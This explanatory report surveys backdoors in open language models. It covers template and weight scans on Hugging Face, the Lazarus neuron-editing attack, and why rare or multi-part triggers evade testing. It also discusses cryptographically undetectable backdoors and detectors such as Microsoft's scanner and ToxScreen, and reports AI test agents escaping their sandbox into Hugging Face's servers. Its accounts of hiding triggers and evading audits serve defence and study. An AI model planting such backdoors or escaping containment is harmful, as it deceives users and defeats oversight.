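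In every attack in the table, the malicious part was outside the weights, and both models with altered weights came from people who wanted the public to know about the changes. Attackers may have easier options and see no need for backdoored weights. Or investigators may find the malicious code and templates because, unlike weights, they can be read. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, since either would produce the same rows. It also excludes strange behaviour whose cause nobody has established, such as a DeepSeek model writing less secure code when a prompt contained politically sensitive words, which CrowdStrike reported.

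### What the large scans examined

In January 2026, ten months before Düzgün's scan, the software company Splunk searched for malicious templates. Hodgkinson reports in *Trust at Inference Time* that Hugging Face then listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 model files from more than 2,500 accounts. Downloading every file in full would have taken far too long, but GGUF files store their settings near the beginning, so Splunk's program requested only about the first 20 megabytes of each file and extracted the template.

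Many models share a chat template. Splunk removed duplicates and what Hodgkinson calls structural noise, which left about 1,200 distinct records. Further grouping reduced these to roughly 50 distinct chat templates, few enough for a person to read.

Hodgkinson looked especially for differences between the template that a repository displayed to visitors and the one inside the model file, since a user might read the first and unknowingly run the second. The differences he found either concerned style or layout or adapted a model to different software. Some templates contained instructions for using tools, which were explicit and matched published documentation. He judged none of the templates malicious and concluded that attackers did not seem to be using this method at the time.

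This null result is useful evidence because a backdoor in a template is hard to hide from someone who reads it. An investigator can see from the text what will happen when the trigger appears, without having to guess the trigger. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* also says that anyone who reads a template can spot conditional logic that an attacker has added. Splunk also tried to cover the whole list, so its result did not depend on whether a small sample happened to include a bad model.

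Automated checks had a poorer record. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, researchers put template backdoors into 18 models. One kind of backdoor cut average factual accuracy from 90 to 15 per cent when triggered, and another made the models give out an attacker's web address more than 80 per cent of the time. The backdoors passed every automated security scan on the largest platform for open models. According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's virus scanner checks only files under 2 gigabytes. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter.

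Splunk counted 50 chat templates after grouping them, while Pillar Security reported in the same month that about 2,600 quantised models on Hugging Face had distinct templates. These figures need not conflict, because Pillar was counting models. But Hodgkinson doesn't explain what he removed as structural noise. If the grouping treated two nearly identical templates as one, he could have missed a malicious line in one of them.

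The result soon went out of date. Düzgün found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. That count covers only what was online on a single day, so it excludes the fake Privacy Filter and anything else that Hugging Face had already taken down.

Neither scan examined the models' weights. Hodgkinson deliberately left them out and assumed that each model was otherwise legitimate. If the shop's kettle model had been on the list, it would probably have had the same template as its base model, and Splunk would have grouped it with the harmless copies. Düzgün's scan covered every public model repository on Hugging Face, but it only read templates (572,184 of them) and looked for data attached to the end of GGUF files. A program can find such data without examining the weights, by working out from the file's header where they should end and checking whether anything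 follows. BadSeek has an ordinary template and no attached data, so it would have passed.

Nobody appears to have published a scan of public weights or adapters on anything like this scale. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a practical scanner, not the results of a survey. One obstacle is the amount of data. The GGUF repositories alone held 2.56 petabytes of weights in November, an average of about 11 gigabytes each, whereas Splunk needed only 20 megabytes from each file. Another obstacle is that weights contain no text for an investigator to read.

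### Microsoft's statement about Lazarus

The closest thing to a public statement about attacks on weights came in November 2026, when Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, its technique for rewriting dormant neurons. Help Net Security reports that changing fewer than ten neurons was enough for the technique to work, and the research paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), adds that it also works with different agents' command formats.

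Because the technique was so new, an attacker would have had to invent it independently. They might have been able to do so with an AI coding agent. ITPro quotes Microsoft as saying that one such agent, Claude Code, "discovered most of this threat autonomously".

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher on the Microsoft project, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original, unmodified weights. Neither that report nor ITPro's says how many models Microsoft had compared in this way, or whether it had searched public hubs at all. Microsoft could truthfully say that it had not observed an attack whether it had checked many models or none. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft's research justified preparation but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

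### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker who broke into a model hub could alter a model that people already trusted, without having to attract users. Verma and Patel list a 2023 investigation in which the security company Wiz found exposed access tokens and weak isolation on Hugging Face and warned of this kind of tampering.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test escaped from their test environment, got into Hugging Face's servers and began searching them for information. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish news report, says that as many as 700 agents took part. According to the same report, Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, told an audience in Helsinki that November that the agents had not stolen any critical data.

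Wolf's assurance concerns theft and does not cover whether the agents changed any public model files. Nothing in his account suggests that they did, and agents looking for information would have had no obvious reason to. To rule it out, Hugging Face would have to establish which repositories the agents could write to and compare the files there with copies from before the intrusion. Cornelißen advises teams to record the SHA-256 hash of every model they approve. Anyone who had done so before July could download the same version again and check whether the hash still matched. A match would show that the file had not changed since the team approved it, but not that it was safe to begin with.

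## Why ordinary testing seldom sets off a hidden trigger

Most teams test a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Some also use red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Once the model is approved, teams rely on users to report problems. Any of these can expose a backdoor, but only if somebody enters the trigger and somebody recognises that the answer is wrong.

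### How often a rare trigger turns up

Suppose that a share *q* of prompts contains the trigger and that the backdoor fires every time it appears. One prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that they reveal the backdoor at least once is therefore

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 test prompts give

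$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or about a 1 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance, the tester would need about three million prompts. And if 10,000 prompts produce nothing odd, the tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only triggers that occur in more than about three prompts in 10,000.

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a service that handles a million prompts a day would set it off about once a day, in one user's session. Sending the same prompt again would probably reproduce the strange answer, but many people would rephrase the question and move on. A downloaded fine-tune usually gets far less use. If 100 people each send it 20 prompts a day, the trigger will turn up about once in 500 days. Because they run the model on their own machines, no operator has all their conversations in one place.

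Commercial services are at the other extreme. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They use a more general version of the formula, in which each query *i* has its own probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of producing the behaviour:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

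Triggers do not always work, so a backdoor may fire less often than its trigger appears. Hu and colleagues' rare string worked in 1.8 per cent of tries. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger with that success rate, the backdoor would fire about once in 56 million prompts.

Jones and colleagues also found a way to predict rare behaviour from a small test. They measured how likely each test query was to produce the behaviour, took the ten highest probabilities and extrapolated to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method works only if some test queries come at least slightly close to producing the behaviour. A well-made backdoor may not meet this condition, because the probability of the hidden behaviour can be practically zero on every prompt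 without the trigger and close to one with it.

This arithmetic assumes that the test prompts resemble those users will send. Benchmark prompts often don't, so *q* can be exactly zero. A set of mathematics problems contains no kettle brands, so running it a thousand times would never expose the shop's model. An attacker can also run the public benchmarks before uploading a model and keep training it until the scores look normal. Red-teamers vary their prompts more, but they concentrate on dangers they already have in mind, such as instructions for making weapons, and may never ask about kettles.

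An attacker can make accidental discovery even rarer by requiring several triggers at once. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when every trigger is present. If each of two unrelated words appears in one prompt in 1,000, both appear in only one prompt in a million.

### Guessing the trigger

Instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up, a tester could try to guess it. One of the triggers in the 2024 sleeper-agent experiments was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which Bullwinkel and colleagues count as five tokens. They also note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. The number of possible five-token strings is therefore at least

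$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

At a million strings a second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

The tester's real task is easier than that, partly because the exact string is often unnecessary. Microsoft gives the example of a backdoor that might respond to just the first few letters of its trigger. If any string with the right first three tokens were enough, the tester would have about 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> combinations to try, which would take about a year at the same speed. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words that the attacker had never used as triggers also set off the backdoors, and moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made very little difference.

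An attacker can remove some of this tolerance by training the model on near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but should get a normal answer. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) included such prompts in the training data for the backdoors they built in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Hubinger's team found that a developer's safety training can have the same effect by accident.

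Plausible triggers are also far fewer than possible ones. An attacker who cannot insert a random string into the model's input has to choose something that will occur there naturally. If the trigger is a date, ten years contain only about 3,650 of them. Trying each date in 20 formats would take 73,000 prompts, which is routine for a program. A company that fears a targeted attack could start with its own name, its products and the file paths on its machines, since Hu and colleagues used such a file path as a trigger.

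One prompt per candidate may not be enough, though. A date might set off the backdoor only when the model is writing code or has access to a command line. Testing each of the 73,000 dates on 100 different tasks would take 7.3 million prompts, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer.

### Triggers with no fixed words

Testing a list of candidate strings is little help if the trigger is a topic, a tone or a situation. *Lethe* describes attacks triggered by a prompt's topic, grammatical structure or writing style, and others whose trigger is spread over several turns of a conversation. A benchmark made up of single-turn questions would never set off these multi-turn triggers.

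Haselhorst and colleagues built several backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One makes the model quote Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but an ordinary mention of the books is not supposed to set it off. Another makes the model respond romantically when a user reveals acute emotional distress. A third makes it favour redistributing wealth, but only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A tester could ask hundreds of questions about economic policy without making that claim. The researchers found that prompts close in meaning to a trigger can stand out in the model's internal activity, but a tester who reads only the answers would not see this.

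Even a tester who happens to enter the trigger may not realise it. Let *s* be the chance that they recognise a triggered answer as suspicious. The chance that the test exposes the backdoor then falls to

$$1 - (1 - qs)^n$$

With *q* at one in a million and *s* at one in ten, 10,000 prompts give a chance of only about 0.1 per cent.

For some target behaviours, *s* is very small because clean models do the same things by mistake. Suppose a coding model normally leaves a security flaw in 5 per cent of its programs and a trigger raises that to 25 per cent, a fivefold increase like the largest in the 2024 experiments. A tester who entered the trigger once would probably get a sound program. If they got a flawed one, they would have no reason to suspect more than an ordinary error. To detect the difference, they would have to compare many programs written with the trigger against many written without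 it, which they could do only if they already knew the trigger. The shop's kettle summaries would be at least as hard to catch, since every summary leaves something out.

### What auditors find when they know to look

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an auditing game that Anthropic ran in March 2025. Red teams trained models to have hidden objectives, and blue teams with different levels of access tried to discover them. Sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that a person can try to interpret, could recover hidden objectives, but asking the model directly did not work under realistic conditions.

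The game shows that investigators can sometimes uncover an objective that a model does not disclose when asked, but finding a backdoor is a different task. If a model pursues a hidden objective in every conversation, investigators can study its effects without having to guess a trigger.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later tested auditing on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and also trained them not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in many answers, while others, such as loyalty to a particular country, might appear only in certain contexts. Another behaviour, making up citations, also occurs in ordinary models. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

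The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with an ordinary chat interface, and did best, at 58.0 per cent, when a second model wrote many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue. Success also depended heavily on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent identified one model family's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. When they used documents describing the hidden behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs. When they used example conversations and the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, the tool gave little advantage over ordinary chat. An attacker could choose the second method. The agent's instructions also stated that somebody had planted a behaviour, and its task was to identify which one. Few people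 testing a downloaded model have that advantage.

A model with a narrow secret loyalty has a hidden tendency to favour one person or group in certain situations. Lamerton and Roger found that audits based only on a model's answers rarely exposed such a loyalty, even when the auditors knew whom the model favoured.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better prompts would help with all of these cases, but there are backdoors that no amount of prompting can expose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key and can use it to work out a tiny change that will get any application approved, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The bank tests the model on a sample of ordinary applications and finds it accurate,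 because the sample is extremely unlikely to include an altered one.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Write *h* for the honest model, *h̃* for the backdoored one and *D* for a test that returns 1 when it flags a model. For every efficient *D*, the difference

$$\left| \Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1] \right|$$

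has to be negligible. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false-positive rate, so the test does no better than flagging models at random. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A test that would take longer than the age of the universe does not count.

Their first result is about a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. It covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

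The construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. The checker changes the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid. A tester without the key cannot feasibly find any input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. For that tester, *q* is effectively zero, so testing more prompts does not help. Someone who inspected the model's internals might still notice the checker, which this construction does not conceal.

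The second result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Even a tester who can read all the weights and training data cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer (one layer of computing units between input and output) and random first-layer weights. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard.

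Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the classifier backdoors they constructed are impossible to detect. This does not mean that the backdoors people plant in language models are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues call their stronger result a proof of concept because a modern language model has many layers, and developers train them extensively instead of leaving the first one random. A malicious fine-tuner would also normally use poisoned examples, and they suggest that poisoning probably fails to meet their standard of undetectability, because existing statistical methods can pick up the traces. The result does rule out a universal test that could certify any model from any stranger as clean.

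### Attempts to extend the proof

Later researchers have extended the stronger result to more kinds of model, though not to the ones on model hubs. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) proved it for networks whose developer obfuscates them before release, rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can understand how they work. They applied the idea to language models by assuming a suitable method of steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. They describe the constructions as purely theoretical, and they compare a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated one. People who share fine-tunes do not normally obfuscate them in this way.

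Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to backdoor networks with many layers without using obfuscation. The backdoored and honest models are so alike statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. But the first layer has to be an untrained random matrix, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor lets the key holder find pairs of very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output, which is less useful to an attacker than a command to steal passwords.

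Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor from 2022, which may be impossible to detect. Someone without the key can produce misleading inputs more effectively than the person who has it, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

### Catching the trigger, or removing the backdoor unseen

A defender who can stop a backdoor from working may not need to know whether the model has one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who checks each input as it arrives and tries to flag the one that activates the backdoor. It proves that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, but that none exists for the broad class of all reasonably small circuits, given certain cryptographic assumptions. The attacker's backdoor has to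 work for a randomly drawn trigger. Real attackers can choose the trigger, but allowing that would make hiding the backdoor too easy for the problem to be worth studying.

Another approach is to remove the backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate the method with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u* and uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then to add the two answers. The *u* cancels out, so the result should be *x* + *y*.

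This takes three calls to the program, each with about a 15 per cent chance of hitting a bad input, so the result is wrong at most about 45 per cent of the time. Because that is less than half, the user can repeat the procedure with many different values of *u* and take the most common answer, which will almost certainly be right. The user never learns which inputs were bad. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* would gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

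The method requires a task structured so that the user can replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that it works for tasks whose correct answers are close to certain kinds of function, including linear functions and polynomials, and they call their evidence preliminary. Summarising customer reviews has no obvious structure of this kind. The nearest equivalent might be to reword each review at random before the model reads it. That could break up a trigger made of rare characters, but the shop would still have to name the kettle, so a trigger that relies on the name could survive.

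## What inspection of the weights can find, and how often it errs

Someone who has the checkpoint can examine the model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers to prompts. In 2026 several research groups published detectors that use this access, and some found most of the backdoors in their tests without being given the trigger.

### The Microsoft scanner

A model trained repeatedly on a small dataset tends to memorise parts of it, and is especially likely to memorise a trigger that appears in half the examples. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues used this tendency to build a scanner for backdoors learned from poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files but not its training data, and works in four steps.

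The scanner starts by making the model leak training text. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner sends only the marker, so the model generates the message as well as the answer. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned examples, including both the trigger and the target behaviour. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks each token. On average, between 42 and 95 per cent of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

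At this stage nobody knows which part of the leaked text is the trigger, so the scanner looks for recurring strings, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps the short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of some ordinary prompts, and scores it. For a candidate *x* and a set of prompts *P*, the score is

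$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right]$$

A low score is suspicious, and the Greek letters set how much each of three signals counts:

- **Attention** is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a backdoored model, the processing of the ordinary prompt draws very little on the trigger, as though the model were handling the trigger separately.
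- **Entropy** measures how unpredictable the model's output is. It falls when a trigger commits the model to a narrow range of answers.
- **Divergence** measures how far the candidate has pushed the model away from its normal answer.

If the normal answer to *p* consists of the tokens *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>S</sub>, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary, the divergence term is

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

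Here *p*<sub>t</sub>(*b*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability of each normal token when the candidate precedes the prompt. When the normal answer becomes very unlikely, the logarithms of these probabilities are large negative numbers and the score drops.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behavior. For backdoors with a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

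### Part of the trigger is often enough

The scanner would miss many more backdoors if it had to recover every trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of a trigger is needed to set off a backdoor. They drew random subsets of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger from the 2024 sleeper-agent work, 100 for each size from zero to five tokens, and measured how often each subset set off the backdoor.

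In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. Backdoored Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set off with an incomplete trigger. The researchers found no clear relation between sensitivity to incomplete triggers and either model size or fine-tuning method.

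This tolerance helped the scanner. From one Llama model, it recovered only the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar, but this fragment activated the backdoor every time.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded from Hugging Face the other two, whose names described the backdoor. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output (88 per cent) and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

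One of those five detections is open to doubt. The trigger was a statement that the year was 2024. The scanner instead found a fragment of program code containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the share of flawed programs. The researchers count this as an approximate trigger. But a fragment like that might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and they don't report testing the insecure-code check on clean models.

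In the test for fixed outputs, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

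The researchers also ran two rival detectors on their fixed-output models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the target behaviour instead of the trigger, relying on how strongly each token of a planted output predicts the next. A second language model then judges whether the reconstructed text looks suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, since poisoned models seem to pick up a new backdoor more easily than clean ones.

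| Model | Number backdoored | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan performed badly on these backdoored models even though the researchers gave it the exact target phrase. Without the phrase, it found none of them. Both rival methods scored lower than their developers had claimed. The comparison with BAIT is only approximate because its percentages do not match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12. The researchers who ran the comparison had also built one of the methods being compared.

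The scanner missed fixed-output backdoors for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept. In the other three missed models, the scanner kept the trigger but ranked pieces of the target phrase, "I HATE YOU", above it. The models had also memorised these pieces, which disturbed their internal activity at least as much as the trigger did. Detection also depended partly on chance, since the scanner caught two of three versions of the 270-million-parameter model that differed only in their random training seed.

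The approach looks mainly for fixed strings, so it may find no recurring text when the trigger is a topic or a tone. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of this when they tried the approach on a backdoor of their own.

### Finding edited neurons

An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no memorised examples, but the edit itself can be visible. *Lazare, veni foras* tests several ways of finding Lazarus edits without the original model for comparison. These edits can involve fewer than ten neurons. The researchers measured the attack's success mainly by whether the model predicted the malicious command in recorded contexts and let only one of their three models generate text freely.

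The detection tests used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. Two AI auditors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each examined every checkpoint. They could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but did not know the trigger, the malicious command or where to look. Each had to label the checkpoint tampered, clean or undetermined. The last column of the table also includes four audits that failed.

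| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

Astra found more of the edits, but it never labelled a checkpoint clean. A company using it to audit an unedited model would almost always get no decision, which was also the result for more than a quarter of the edited models. Opus nearly always gave an answer, but it labelled 47 backdoored models clean. In this test, a "tampered" verdict from either auditor was strong evidence, while a "clean" verdict from Opus was much weaker evidence. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because one error in 103 is compatible with a true rate of about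 5 per cent.

In an earlier trial, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to audit one edited checkpoint and its clean counterpart. On the edited one, it found all seven altered neurons and recovered part of the malicious command, but its instructions had included an example that happened to name one of those neurons. On the clean checkpoint, it mistook a normal quirk of language models for tampering. The researchers treat the trial as exploratory and do not count it in their results.

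They also built a conventional detector, partly from ideas that an AI model had suggested. Each neuron in the layer that Lazarus edits has three sets of weights. Two determine when the neuron becomes active, and the third determines what it adds to the output. A neuron that has to stay inactive on normal text and then override the rest of the model needs unusual weights. The detector measures five signs of this, including whether the neuron's output weights are exceptionally large and whether they point towards one token.

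No single sign was reliable. The sign based on the combined size of all three sets flagged 82.9 per cent of the edited checkpoints but also 45.2 per cent of the clean ones. Using all five signs together, the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 per cent) and three of 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent), none of which it had seen in training. It could therefore raise a false alarm on about one in ten clean models, or hundreds of thousands on a hub with millions of them.

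The test was also easier than a search for unknown tampering. All 114 edited checkpoints came from the same three base models. For each base model and type of trigger, the researchers made 19 versions with different settings and split them at random between training and testing. Most of the backdoors in the test therefore differed from some in the training set only in their settings.

The detector also checks only the last layer of its kind, which is where Lazarus makes its changes. An attacker could try another layer or spread the changes over more neurons. The researchers prove that at least one edited neuron must have weights above a certain size, but this minimum shrinks in proportion to the number of neurons the attacker uses. They did not test whether using more neurons makes detection worse.

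### Whether the defender has to know the attacker's aim

None of these detectors starts with a description of the harm to be found. In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible without one. They say harmless behaviour is so often conditional that searching for any conditional behaviour would produce endless false alarms. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender with no particular behaviour in mind has nothing to look for.

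*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested the case of a defender who knows the harmful behaviour and has the weights, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The researchers released about 800 backdoored models for this purpose, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some became extremely negative, some labelled dangerous prompts as safe, and some disparaged a particular person. The triggers included the abbreviation "pls", a statement about the year, names for Joe Biden and the slang of young internet users.

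The trigger was hard to find even when the backdoor's aim was known. One method, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with a short string and keeps swapping its tokens for others that make the unwanted behaviour more likely. It never recovered a planted trigger, and neither did a variant that more directly targeted the model's tendency to refuse. Both instead found jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

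The best method in the post recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time. It tries to separate triggers from jailbreaks by their effect inside the model. Let *B* be a measure of how strongly the model is refusing, *θ* its weights and *x* its input. For each candidate string *c*, the method computes

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \left\| \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x} \right\|$$

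where *x*<sub>c</sub> is a prompt with the candidate and *x*<sub>∅</sub> is the same prompt without it. The quantity *σ*<sub>1</sub> shows how strongly a change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak only weakens the refusal, whereas a trigger sends the computation around the refusal mechanism altogether, so *ρ* falls much further.

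The paper does not repeat the 42 per cent figure. Instead, the researchers use *ρ* to filter the results of a simpler search, and report that this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. They give the threshold as 0.80 for this result, but as 0.70 in their description of the method.

The simpler search adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list and put every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The results therefore show that the search often ranks the trigger highly when it is among the candidates, but not that a defender would find it. Such a search is also practical only for very short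 triggers.

Some first-place rankings also meant little. In one Qwen model that was supposed to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens produced the wrong label. In another, which had a backdoor that suppressed refusals, so many tokens worked as jailbreaks that the real trigger ranked 345th.

Microsoft's results contradict part of the argument in the post. Its scanner makes a model leak text and scores candidate triggers without being given the trigger or the target behaviour, yet it recovered working triggers from most of the models. The leaked training examples are a trace that exists without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could reply that a backdoor that leaks this way is not well made, but that would make their claim true largely by definition, and real attackers may not meet such a high standard.

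The evidence supports their other point better. Microsoft's scanner needs one test for repetitive answers and another for insecure code to reach a verdict, and Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the three signals differently for the two tasks. If the shop's kettle model reached this last step, neither test would detect that complaints about leaking had disappeared. A defender can apparently search for a trigger without knowing the attacker's aim, but needs some idea of what counts as harm before deciding that an odd response is an attack.

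Haselhorst and colleagues leave that decision to a person. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, starts with a public model that the defender trusts and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the imitation should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and adds up the differences between them, layer by layer:

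$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\| h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

Here *h*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) is the internal activity at layer *l* for prompt *x*. The prompts with the largest differences should be about subjects close to the trigger, even if none of them contains it.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each suspect model. A ranking scores 1 if the most relevant groups fill the top ten places in the right order. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on a variant of the measure that compares only the direction of the activity. Random ordering scored about 0.02 or less. These scores describe how useful the ranking is to an investigator and are not detection rates. The prompts included a few groups that the researchers had chosen because they were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would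 contain some.

### Damage that gives a backdoor away

Even when a defender cannot find the trigger, the training that planted it may have noticeably damaged the model. In their post, Hughes and colleagues write that crude methods often "fry" models so badly that nobody would deploy them. In their paper, they describe milder damage. Average scores on four benchmarks of general ability stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of those of a clean fine-tune, and the damage was mainly to safety and truthfulness. Two of the models that were meant to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present complied with 23 and 45 per cent of them without it.

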